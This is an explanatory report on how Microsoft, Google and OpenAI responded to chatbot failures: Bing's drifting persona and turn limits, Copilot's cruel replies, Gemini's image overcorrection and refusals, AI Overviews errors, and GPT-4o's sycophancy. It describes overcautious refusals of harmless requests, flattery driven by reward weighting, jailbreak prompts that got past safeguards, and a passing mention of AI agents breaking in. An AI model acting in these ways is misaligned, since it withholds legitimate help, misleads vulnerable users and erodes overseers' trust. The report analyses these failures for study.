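In February, Microsoft traced the problems to chat sessions of 15 or more questions. It first set a limit well below that number, but by June 1 it allowed 30 questions per session, twice the length at which it had found problems. Either the chatbot had become more stable or Microsoft was willing to take more risk.

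There is some evidence that the chatbot had improved. gHacks reported that the model had sometimes failed to distinguish its own answers from search results and users' questions, and that Microsoft had added tags to mark who said what. This was a more fundamental fix than a turn limit because it addressed one of the two causes Microsoft had named, though tags would not stop the model from copying a user's tone. When Microsoft raised the limit to 10, its consumer marketing chief, Yusuf Mehdi, credited "steady progress with quality of experience". He gave no measurements, so outsiders could not tell how much of the progress came from the tags, from other changes to the model or from users losing interest in provoking it.

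By September 2023, Parakhin said the cap served mainly to slow down automated programs and to remind people to start afresh when they changed the subject. He no longer described it as a safety measure. Search Engine Roundtable (2023) quotes him as writing that nobody reached 30 exchanges, even though he often used the chatbot for research. He added that Microsoft could have had a model detect changes of subject, but that the extra step would have made the chatbot slower.

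### The refusals and the tone settings

Besides limiting conversation turns, Microsoft changed the system prompt so that the chatbot refused to discuss its own existence or sentience and ended the conversation when it disagreed with a user. Tom's Hardware found that the chatbot now answered even "How are you?" and "What is Bing Chat?" with "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation", followed by a request for patience.

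This was an overcorrection. It is reasonable to ask a new product what it is, and refusing to answer does nothing for the user's safety. One reader of Tom's Hardware, who had just been invited to try the chatbot, called it "completely boring and useless now". He said he had held better conversations 30 years earlier with Dr. Sbaitso, a simple chatbot that came with PC sound cards. Another reader thought the change made sense because a search assistant has to suit everyone and personality would only get in its way. Some users accused Microsoft of having "lobotomized" Sydney.

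Microsoft then eased its restrictions slightly. About a week after raising the limit to six, it announced that it had improved behaviors that had "unnecessarily constrained responses" or made them seem defensive or adversarial. The same update added a counter that showed users how close they were to the limit.

Microsoft also added three tone settings. "Precise" gave short answers suited to searching, "Creative" gave longer and more descriptive ones, and "Balanced" fell between them. Microsoft had blamed part of the trouble on the model copying the user's tone, and the settings let people choose a tone explicitly. But they did not prevent the copying, and a user who chose "Creative" could still prompt odd replies. Microsoft removed the settings in August 2024.

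The limits annoyed people who had no interest in Sydney. One gHacks reader complained that after a single chat he was told he had used up his daily allowance. Another had no such trouble and found the chatbot very good with code.

### What became written practice

In April 2023, Microsoft published a description of how it managed risks in the new Bing. Under the heading "Limiting conversational drift", it explained that it had learned during the preview that very long sessions could produce answers inconsistent with Bing's intended tone, so it had limited the number of exchanges. Microsoft had introduced the limit as an emergency measure within the previous two months and was still evaluating other approaches.

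The same document describes a more ambitious method for measuring harmful answers. Microsoft could not read millions of conversations, so it simulated some:

1. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to various kinds of harmful content.
2. A second chatbot followed these templates and talked to Bing as if it were a user.
3. GPT-4 labelled the resulting conversations as harmful or harmless, following guidelines adapted from those that expert linguists use.
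4. Microsoft compared GPT-4's labels with human ones and revised the guidelines until the two largely agreed.
5. It then used the labels to calculate how well Bing avoided harmful content.

Microsoft repeated the measurements whenever it changed the product or its safeguards. This makes the method more valuable than any single fix, because fixing one fault can easily cause another. If Microsoft loosens the turn limit, for example, it can rerun the same simulated conversations and see whether more of them go wrong.

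Sydney probably did not cause Microsoft to adopt the method, though. According to Matsakis, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said that the company built "bespoke measurement pipelines" before releasing the chatbot. Microsoft had also begun red teaming GPT-4 in late summer 2022, and other testers had looked for weaknesses in Bing before launch. The turn limit is the only measure in the document that Microsoft explicitly attributed to what it learned about long conversations during the preview.

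The measurements Microsoft listed covered harmful content, ungrounded content (claims that the chatbot's sources do not support) and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. A chatbot that tells a man he doesn't love his wife might pass all of these tests. To detect this, Microsoft would have needed to measure whether its chatbot stayed in character, and the document describes no such measure.

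Microsoft also designed additional classifiers for the chatbot, on top of those it already used in ordinary search.

### The limit in Copilot, and a similar failure in 2024

Microsoft renamed the chatbot Copilot in November 2023. When it updated its description of the safeguards in February 2024, it changed little in the paragraph on conversational drift except the chatbot's name (Microsoft, 2024). A year after the Sydney conversations, the company still listed the turn limit as its measure against drift and was still evaluating other measures.

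By 2024 the limits varied between products. In January, Microsoft vice president Michael Schechter wrote that the free Copilot no longer had a daily limit, though the company watched for automated use (CentrumXP, 2024). But in the middle of that year, Microsoft's *Features in Copilot* still listed limits of 30 exchanges per chat and 300 chats a day for people without a subscription to its workplace version. The two statements may refer to different kinds of account.

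Subscribers to the workplace version had no limit on either. If Microsoft had still thought long conversations were dangerous, it is unlikely to have removed the limit for business customers, who could damage its reputation at least as much. By 2024 the limit probably served mostly to control costs and give people a reason to pay.

A failure much like Sydney occurred in February 2024, when users shared a prompt that made Copilot call itself SupremacyAGI and demand worship, as Windows Central reported. Others got cruel answers with much less effort. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) described a user who said they had post-traumatic stress disorder and asked Copilot not to use emojis because these would cause them "extreme pain". Copilot used one, apologised and used three more. It then wrote that it didn't care whether the user lived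 or died.

Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked Copilot whether he should end it all. Copilot first told him that he had a lot to live for, then suggested that he might not deserve happiness.

Microsoft said that users had deliberately written prompts to get past its safety systems and that people using Copilot as intended would not see such answers. Fraser denied having done anything "particularly sneaky or tricky". Microsoft's explanation is convincing for the SupremacyAGI prompt but less so for Fraser's question, because a chatbot that advises people in distress has to handle that question whatever his reasons for asking.

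Microsoft said it had strengthened its filters and would detect and block prompts of this type. As with Zo, the company responded to a bad answer partly by looking for the messages that led to it. Even a limit of one exchange would not have prevented Fraser's answer, which went wrong in the middle of a single reply.

A plausible explanation is that the model was continuing its own text. Once Copilot had used an emoji after someone begged it not to, the text so far read as if a spiteful character had written it, so more spite was a likely continuation. If so, the fault resembled Sydney's but developed within a few sentences instead of an hour.

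### Has anyone treated the fault itself?

Research since 2025 supports Microsoft's first diagnosis that models get confused over several exchanges. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi, Zhou and Neville, 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming and mathematics. Two of the four researchers worked at Microsoft. They split tasks that fit in a single message into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message, much as a real person might remember a detail and add it later.

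On average, the models scored 39% lower when they got a task in pieces over several messages than when they got the whole task at once. They did nearly as well as on the original tasks when all the pieces came in one message, so splitting up the tasks did not itself cause the drop.

The researchers separated two possible reasons for the drop, lower aptitude and higher unreliability. They defined aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score across repeated attempts, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Aptitude fell by only about 15%, while unreliability more than doubled. The models could still do the tasks, but they often guessed at missing details early, proposed a complete answer too soon and then stuck to it.

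This happened even when the researchers split a task over just two messages, so a limit of five exchanges would not have prevented it. They advised users to gather everything they had said into one message and start a new conversation. Microsoft's February 2023 limit had forced people to do much the same. The models are now old, and the study measured only wrong answers, not changes of character, which were the other half of the Sydney problem.

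Anthropic has studied the other half. Chen, Arditi, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, looked for traits such as malice and sycophancy in a model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally while it processes text. They had a model answer the same questions under instructions to show a trait and under instructions to avoid it, and then took the difference between the averages:

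persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

The result is a vector, a direction in the model's activations (its internal numbers). Moving the activations along it strengthens the trait, and moving them the other way weakens it. Weakening a trait while the model was answering could also make the model less capable. The researchers got better results by adding the unwanted vector during training. The model then had less need to learn the trait from its training data, and when they removed the vector afterwards, it behaved better than it otherwise would have. They tested this on two small open-weight models with seven and eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the results may not carry over to a large commercial model.

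Lu, Gallagher, Michala and colleagues (2026) came closer to reproducing Sydney in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three larger open-weight models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the models' activations. The characters differed most in how much they resembled the usual helpful assistant. The researchers then simulated long conversations on several subjects and tracked where the models stood on this scale.

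The models stayed close to the assistant in conversations about programming, but drifted away from it when users talked about emotional troubles or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. Roose had pressed Sydney about its nature for an hour before it declared its love. A reply's position on the scale depended largely on the user's latest message, which suggests that the subject of a conversation matters more than its length. A turn limit reduces the chance that a conversation reaches such subjects, but it also stops long conversations about code that were unlikely to go wrong.

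The researchers also tested a remedy they call activation capping, which keeps the model's activations within the normal range for the assistant. It roughly halved the harmful answers to prompts designed to push the models into another character, with little or no loss on tests of ability. Unlike Microsoft's cap, it doesn't limit the length of a conversation.

The experiment also weakens Scott's claim that nobody could have discovered the problem in a lab. Lu and her colleagues found the drift without involving the public, by having chatbots play the users. Microsoft was already simulating conversations with Bing in April 2023, though to look for different faults. It could not have measured activations so easily then, but it could have run long, personal conversations and read Bing's replies.

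None of this shows that commercial chatbots use the new methods. Both of Anthropic's papers report experiments on other organisations' open-weight models, and neither presents its method as part of Claude. The methods companies have acknowledged using are simpler. In its published prompts for Claude from late 2025, Anthropic warns the model that it may forget its instructions in a long conversation, and explains that Anthropic may add a reminder to the end of a user's message. The reminder repeats the instructions near the end of the text, where they have more influence on the next reply. Like Microsoft's turn limit, it doesn't change the model, but it lets the conversation continue.

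In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The model might correctly give someone a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that went against its safety training. OpenAI said it was working on the problem, a milder form of which Microsoft had described in Bing two and a half years earlier.

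## What did Google change after Gemini's pictures of people?

On February 1, 2024, Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard, which it renamed Gemini a week later. Later that month, users shared Gemini's pictures of a Black woman as a Viking, an Indian woman as pope and Asian women in Nazi uniform. On February 22, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. In May, while that feature was still off, AI summaries in Google's search engine advised people to eat rocks. On August 28, Google announced that pictures of people would return with a new image model, starting with paying subscribers. Google had tested the new model for historical errors, but its report gave figures only for the older problem of too little diversity.

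### The pictures and the refusals

The best-known examples came from an account on X called End of Wokeness. According to The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024), the account's request for "a portrait of a Founding Father of America" appeared to produce a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another dark-skinned man, all in colonial dress. Elon Musk helped spread the post. Others could easily get similar results. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports that the site's own requests for the founding fathers and for "Popes throughout the ages" produced people of colour in both roles. When asked to make the popes historically accurate, Gemini refused to draw any.

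Gemini also turned down some requests for pictures of white people. Users found that it would make a "glamour shot" of a Chinese, Jewish or South African couple but not of a white one. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* describes a test that asked for a picture of a white person. Gemini replied that this "reinforces harmful stereotypes and generalizations about people based on their race". That reason would also rule out a picture of a Chinese couple, so it doesn't explain why Gemini treated the two requests differently. A language model can give a plausible explanation for a refusal even when that explanation has little to do with the cause.

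It is unclear how common these results were. Shortly before the pause, a Washington Post reporter asked Gemini for pictures of attractive people, a gay couple, and people in various jobs, such as engineering and teaching. Gemini drew white people, although Google wanted variety in this kind of picture. If the reporter's results were typical, Gemini was varying the people it drew as popes but not the people it drew as teachers.

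Some of the mocked pictures were less absurd than others. The Post pointed out that archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain, and that several possible successors to Pope Francis were Black cardinals from Africa. But the Catholic Church does not allow women to become pope, and someone who just asks for a Viking probably wants a typical one.

### What Google blamed

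Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave Google's explanation on February 23. He named two causes:

1. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong.
2. Over time, the model became much more cautious than Google intended. It treated harmless requests as sensitive and refused them.

Raghavan defended the aim behind the tuning, saying that Google has users all over the world and that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see more than one ethnicity. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* similarly argues that a chatbot often has no information about who is using it or whom they expect to see, so a varied set of pictures is more likely to include one that suits them.

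Google was also trying to avoid what Raghavan called "traps" that earlier image generators had fallen into, such as violent or sexual pictures and pictures of real people. Those generators had also stereotyped people. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reports that when OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, requests for a CEO usually produced white men, and "angry man" produced Black men. The Washington Post had found that another generator, Stable Diffusion XL, drew only non-white people when asked for someone receiving social services, although 63% of Americans who got food stamps were white.

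Google had tuned Gemini to avoid a fault that had embarrassed other companies, but the tuning overcorrected and produced false pictures. Removing the tuning would have brought the fault back.

### How a hidden word could change a picture

Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked, and Google declined to answer the Post's questions. Many outsiders suspected that Gemini was adding words to people's requests without showing them. It would work like this:

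1. Someone asks Gemini for a portrait of a Founding Father.
2. Gemini's language model recognises a request for a picture and rewrites it as a more detailed description.
3. The rewriting adds an ethnicity or a gender, so the description now asks for a Founding Father who is Indigenous.
4. Gemini sends the description to Imagen 2, a separate model that draws pictures.
5. Imagen 2 draws an Indigenous man in colonial dress, because the description calls for both.
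6. Gemini shows the picture but not the added words.

The mistake happens in step 3, which doesn't check whether the request already determines what the person should look like. The same step would be harmless for a request such as someone walking a dog, which leaves the person's appearance open.

OpenAI had used this technique since July 2022, which is one reason people suspected that Gemini used it too. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested the later DALL-E 3, where they could read the rewritten descriptions. When they asked for "a group of rich people", the rewritten description began "A diverse group of elegantly dressed people", and slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed a visibly diverse group. When they asked only for "rich people", the description they quote did not mention diversity, and the pictures showed little of it. The words "a group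 of" seemed to trigger the addition. A system that reacts to wording this way could easily add diversity to a request for a picture of a group of popes.

They also asked for "a successful person" 20 times. Every picture showed someone who appeared to be a young white man. None of the rewritten descriptions mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, so the image model had supplied those details.

Imagen 2 also tended to draw people with light skin. Google's technical report *Imagen 3* (2024) compares Imagen 2 with its successor on general requests for people. About 69% of Imagen 2's results fell within the three lightest skin tones on a ten-step scale. Imagen 2 is therefore unlikely to have drawn four non-white Founding Fathers unprompted, which suggests that the variety came from the Gemini app.

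The system may also have added words to a request shown in a screenshot on Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet jokes. A user had asked for a picture of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company. Gemini declined to draw specific people but offered a written description with "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", though the user had mentioned none. However, a language model can also invent such a remark without any added words.

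Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, suggested another possibility to the Post. Google might have generated more pictures than it showed, for example ten per request, and displayed the four showing people with the darkest skin. Ranking pictures this way could have made the problem worse, but it can't fully explain the Native American Founding Father, because Imagen 2 would have had to generate that picture before it could be ranked.

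*Google's Culture of Fear*, an article by Solana that is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, gives the most detailed account. Unnamed employees told him that a smaller language model rewrote the requests, and that Google had trained it on examples another model wrote while following several pages of instructions about diversity. They also said the team knew about the problem before launch. If so, more testing would not have been enough, because Google released the feature despite a known fault.

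| Part of the explanation | Basis |
|---|---|
| Imagen 2 drew the pictures | Google's own account (Raghavan) |
| Google tuned the feature to show a range of people | Google's own account (Raghavan) |
| Gemini's rewriting added ethnicities and genders | Inference from OpenAI's practice and users' screenshots (Ars Technica) |
| Google ranked pictures by skin tone | Mitchell's suggestion (The Washington Post) |
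| A separate model did the rewriting, and Google knew of the fault before launch | Unnamed employees (Solana) |

"Tuning" could mean training or a change to the instructions, and the difference affects how hard the repair was. Ars Technica suggested that Google could tell the system not to add diversity when a request concerned history. An engineer could write that instruction in minutes, but it would not have helped with the refusals, which Raghavan attributed to the model becoming too cautious.

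### The pause and Pichai's memo

On February 21, Google said it was working to improve the pictures "immediately". A day later, it paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, Tom's Guide reported in *Google Gemini temporarily halts AI-generated images of humans amid uproar* (2024). The pause blocked harmless pictures of people as well as the inaccurate ones of popes.

Jack Krawczyk, who led work on Gemini, wrote that it would continue to show a variety of people in response to open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog, to reflect Google's worldwide users (Fortune, 2024). He promised further tuning for historical subjects.

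On February 27, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to the staff. Albergotti (2024), in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*, printed the memo in full. Pichai promised:

- structural changes;
- updated product guidelines;
- improved launch processes;
- robust tests and red teaming;
- technical recommendations.

He gave no dates and did not explain how anyone could check whether Google had done these things. Google already did red teaming. It had disclosed in July 2023 that it had a team dedicated to finding faults in its AI products, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), so the promise can only have meant more or better red teaming.

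The memo also covered Gemini's written answers, one of which had treated Musk's influence on society as comparable to Hitler's. Switching off pictures didn't affect such answers. Albergotti thought the fault lay in the fine-tuning and safeguards rather than the underlying models, and he expected that Google could fix it.

### How long the pictures stayed off

At the time of the memo, Google expected to restore the feature within a few weeks, according to The Decoder's *Google boss Pichai calls history-distorting AI images "completely unacceptable"*. Google took six months to announce the feature's return, and most users waited longer to use it.

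| Date | What happened | Days since the pause |
|---|---|---|
| February 22, 2024 | Google paused pictures of people | 0 |
| August 28, 2024 | Google announced their return | 188 |
| October 9, 2024 | Google listed them for Gemini Advanced, its paid plan | 230 |
| October 21, 2024 | Google listed them for business customers with a Gemini add-on | 242 |
| February 2025 | Free users in the United States began to get them | About a year |

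The October dates come from Google's *Release Notes*. In August, Google said that paying users would start getting the feature "over the coming days", so some probably had it before October. The date for free users is less certain. It comes from the technology writer Tess Ryan, who described a gradual release to people using the app in English.

Google offered the feature first in English to people on the Advanced, Business and Enterprise plans, according to its August announcement, *New in Gemini*. This gave people a reason to pay and gave Google a smaller audience to learn from, much as Microsoft had when it first released Zo only on Kik.

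Gemini would still not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, pictures of children, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. These rules deal with the other dangers Raghavan had mentioned, which Google had been trying to avoid all along. They would not have prevented the inaccurate pictures of the Founding Fathers.

Google has since relaxed its approach to real people in at least one respect. In May 2026 it began letting adult subscribers put a realistic avatar of themselves into videos made with a model called Gemini Omni.

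### Did Google keep its promises?

The technical report on Imagen 3, the model that replaced Imagen 2, is the clearest evidence that Google kept some of its promises. The model's red team looked specifically for historical inaccuracies and harmful stereotypes. Another group, separate from the developers, tested directly for the February fault by looking for pictures that did not match the people requested, including when the request named a historical or cultural group.

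But the report gives the result of this test in one sentence, which states that the model "matched user expected behavior". The report does not list the requests, give their number or describe any failures.

The report covers the opposite fault in much more detail. In one test, Google generated 100 pictures for each of 140 professions, then used classifiers to estimate the skin tone, gender and age of the people shown.

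| Measure | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Three lightest skin tones | 71% | 59% |
| Two darkest skin tones | 0% | 0.3% |
| Appears feminine, where the gender was clear | 30% | 36% |

In a separate test, the share of requests for which all the pictures showed people of the same apparent gender fell from 50% to about 15%. Imagen 3's pictures were still skewed towards light skin and men, but less than Imagen 2's.

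These figures cannot show whether Google fixed the false pictures, because a system that gave every pope a random ethnicity would do well on a measure that rewards variety. They do suggest a better way to repair the fault, though. If the image model produces a reasonable range of engineers by itself, the app has less need to add hidden words to requests, and so fewer chances to add them to a request for a picture of a pope. Mitchell had similarly argued that companies should improve their training data instead of correcting the results afterwards. According to the report, Google reviewed how the training data represented people, and used generated captions to make the concepts in it more varied.

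Google tested Imagen 3 separately from the products built on it, and warned in its report that those products may behave differently. If the Gemini app caused the fault by rewriting requests, Google would need to test the whole app to show that it had fixed the fault. In its August announcement, Google said it had improved its test sets, red teaming and product principles for pictures of people, but it included no results.

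Google's promise of a better launch process is harder to judge. The report describes a serious process in which a team outside development runs tests on data kept apart from the training data, and the Responsibility and Safety Council at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, then reviews the results before release. But the report presents this approach as "in line with previous releases", so at least part of it probably predates the scandal. The report also doesn't state that failing a fairness test stops a release.

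### The case for Google

Google did considerably more than patch the feature. It withdrew Gemini's pictures of people 21 days after they became available and kept them off for about six months, while OpenAI continued to offer a rival generator. Google could have added one instruction about historical subjects, which would probably have stopped most of the viral pictures, and restored the feature that week. Microsoft, by comparison, began loosening Bing's turn limit after four days.

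Google also brought the feature back with a different model, Imagen 3, after testing it for the kind of historical inaccuracies that had caused the scandal. Google would surely have replaced Imagen 2 eventually, so the scandal can't explain every improvement in the figures. The testing for historical inaccuracies is easier to connect to the scandal, because the report mentions "real-world incidents" among the things that guided Google's assessment of Imagen 3's risks, and Gemini's pictures were the obvious recent example.

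The length of the pause is weaker evidence of thorough work than it seems, because Google never explained why a few weeks became six months. It may have found the fault harder to fix than expected, waited for Imagen 3 to be ready, or decided that another round of bad pictures would hurt the company more than the missing feature.

### AI Overviews, eleven weeks after the memo

On May 14, 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. These summaries, written by a version of Gemini, appear above the ordinary search results. Within days, users were sharing absurd ones. SiliconANGLE (2024) later reported that the feature suggested one a day when asked how many rocks a person should eat, and that it included glue in a pizza recipe.

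Other answers were more dangerous. The online publication Indicator reported that AI Overviews had misidentified poisonous mushrooms, given wrong advice on rattlesnake bites and claimed that Barack Obama is Muslim.

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained the errors in Google's *AI Overviews* at the end of May. The feature finds web pages and summarises them, so it usually goes wrong when it misunderstands a question or a page, or when there is little good material. Before the screenshots spread, almost nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, and few serious pages discuss it. But a geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject, and the feature summarised the joke as advice. The advice about glue came from a discussion forum.

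Reid also warned that many of the screenshots were fake. She wrote that Google had never shown the supposed answers about leaving dogs in cars or smoking while pregnant.

She said Google had made more than a dozen technical improvements, including these:

- better detection of nonsensical questions, so that they no longer trigger an overview;
- less use of satire and humour;
- less use of forum posts and other user-written material where it could mislead;
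- fewer overviews for kinds of question where they had not been helpful;
- further restrictions for questions about health.

Unlike the pause on pictures, these repairs left the feature running and mostly changed which pages it could draw on and when it appeared. Reid said Google does not simply fix questions one by one, and rules about satire or forums should catch some jokes that nobody has complained about yet. But those rules don't teach the model to recognise a joke, so the feature can still repeat one from a page that looks serious.

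Reid described extensive testing before launch, including red teaming, samples of typical questions and trials on a share of real searches. As described, this was the testing Pichai had promised. It still missed the fault, probably because it relied so heavily on what people normally ask. Gemini's tuning had a similar weakness, as it worked for pictures of a person walking a dog but failed on the less common request for a pope. Testing a sample of common requests gives a good estimate of how a product usually behaves, but viral failures tend to come from requests too rare to appear in the sample.

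Google's figures have the same limitation. Reid wrote that fewer than one in 7 million different searches with an AI Overview broke the company's content policies, which cover harmful and obscene material. That number doesn't include overviews that were simply wrong. She also reported that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the extracts from web pages that Google had long displayed above its results. Indicator's writer had reported on problems with those snippets seven years earlier.

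AI Overviews came out only eleven weeks after Pichai's memo, and much of the testing may have been finished before he wrote it, so this fault doesn't show that his reforms failed. But he had promised helpful, accurate and unbiased information in all of Google's products, and the launch put the feature in front of every American who used its search engine. A red team that spent a few days asking silly questions would have had a good chance of finding the fault, since the public found it that quickly.

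## What did OpenAI change after GPT-4o began flattering users?

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model praised terrible ideas and went along with people's delusions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company promised to test new models for sycophancy and to stop a launch if a model behaved badly. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o that August, flattered people much less by OpenAI's own measurements, but so many users complained that OpenAI brought the old model back for a time. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behavior, though probably more in response to break-ins by its own AI agents that summer than because of its 2025 promise.

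### What the update did

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. ChatGPT praised a business plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". When someone wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth "so clearly and powerfully". Another user said that after an hour of conversation, it insisted they were a messenger from God.

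The business plan was funny, but the reply about medication could have hurt someone. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, and the company had only recently noticed how many now asked it for deeply personal advice.

GPT-4o flattered users before April, as did other companies' models. The update made the flattery much worse, so restoring the earlier version could not remove it completely.

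### How the training went wrong

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and the weight given to each affects what a model learns. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

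Trying the new signal was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people tend to like being agreed with, and a click doesn't show whether the user got good advice or just enjoyed the answer.

An invented example shows how a change of weights can turn honest answers into flattering ones. Someone asks a model about a weak business plan. The honest answer, which explains why the plan will lose money, scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval. The flattering answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on approval. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the total scores are:

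honest answer = 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering answer = 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering answer wins when 0.6 + 0.3*w* is greater than 0.8 − 0.3*w*, which happens once *w* is more than one third.

| Weight of approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.66 | Honesty |
| 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.675 | Honesty |
| 0.35 | 0.695 | 0.705 | Flattery |

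Suppose approval starts with a weight of 0.20 and the company plans three changes that each raise it by 0.05. If engineers test each change alone, the weight never exceeds 0.25 and the honest answer always scores higher. With all three in place, the weight is 0.35 and the flattering answer scores higher by a tiny margin. But training repeats the comparison over a huge number of answers and keeps pushing the model toward flattery.

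OpenAI published no weights, and its real system must be far more complicated than the example. Still, the example fits OpenAI's statement that each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI normally tests many adjustments separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates that model before release, so it had a chance to notice the flattery in the combined model.

OpenAI's explanations leave some doubt about what was new. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it generally used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to teach its models. In the longer post of May 2, it said the April update added a reward signal based on this data. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the data this way before, since it had been collecting it for a couple of years.

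The system prompt may have contributed too. Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" (Georgetown Law). If he was right, some of the flattery came from OpenAI's instructions to the model rather than the model's training.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

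| Check | What OpenAI looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed sets of questions | Skill at tasks such as mathematics and coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm that a malicious user could cause | No specific test for sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
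| A/B test | Whether a small group of users liked the new version | They seemed to like it |

In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used ChatGPT. Much the same kind of evidence had helped cause the flattery. A model trained to win people's approval will do well when tested on approval, so the A/B test was not an independent check on the training.

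It also measured immediate reactions. Someone whose business plan ChatGPT has just praised will probably be pleased that day and may not regret the advice until months later, after the test has ended.

The staff who tried the model in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks" came closest to finding the problem. These testers know the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, and judge whether a new version follows it. None explicitly reported sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the behavior felt slightly off.

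OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' vague unease because users in the A/B test liked it. It later called this "the wrong call". The decision was harder at the time than it looks now, because a company that cancelled every update that felt a little strange to somebody would release very few. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days and asked the testers to work out what was bothering them. They might have found the problem by discussing a few bad business plans with the model.

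OpenAI also had reason to look for flattery. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". But OpenAI had not written a test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users was not yet part of the release process.

Georgetown Law's brief links the failure to cuts to safety work at OpenAI, which dissolved one of its safety teams in 2024 and, according to the Financial Times, greatly reduced the time and resources for safety testing shortly before the update. Those cuts may have mattered in other ways, but they don't explain this case very well, because OpenAI's safety tests concentrated on malicious users. Longer testing of that kind would not have revealed that the model was too nice to ordinary users.

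### The repair, day by day

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Finished releasing it |
| Saturday and Sunday, April 26–27 | Monitored users' reactions and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as expected |
| Late on Sunday, April 27 | Changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday, April 28 | Began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
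| Friday, May 2 | Published its detailed explanation |

OpenAI changed the system prompt as a temporary measure until the rollback. The company wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's answers less than post-training does.

Rolling back the update was a cruder remedy than retraining because it also discarded any improvements in the update. But OpenAI already knew how the old version behaved with hundreds of millions of users, and ChatGPT stayed available throughout. Google had no such version of Gemini's image feature to return to because the feature was so new.

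### What OpenAI promised

Willison had found OpenAI's first post "relatively thin", but he compared the second to a good report on a service outage, with a personality as the thing that had broken. Between them, the two posts contained promises to:

- train models and write system prompts to steer them away from sycophancy;
- give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction;
- test for sycophancy before releasing a model, and improve other tests of behavior;
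- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
- take hands-on testing more seriously;
- let volunteers try some models in an early "alpha" phase;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations;
- let users choose between several default personalities.

At the end of July, Georgetown Law pointed out in a brief that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged an independent check of them. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, had told Fortune that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Eight days after the brief, OpenAI released GPT-5 and described a change of that kind.

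### Training GPT-5 to flatter less

OpenAI had the model respond to conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, scored each answer for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal in training. In the business plan example, this is like subtracting points for flattery. When approval has a weight of 0.35, the flattering answer leads by only 0.01, so deducting 0.1 from it puts the honest answer ahead. OpenAI can then keep using thumbs-up clicks without training the model to flatter.

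OpenAI tested the result with a fixed set of messages that could tempt a model into flattery. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Sycophancy score | Compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most recent version | 0.145 | |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 | 64% lower |
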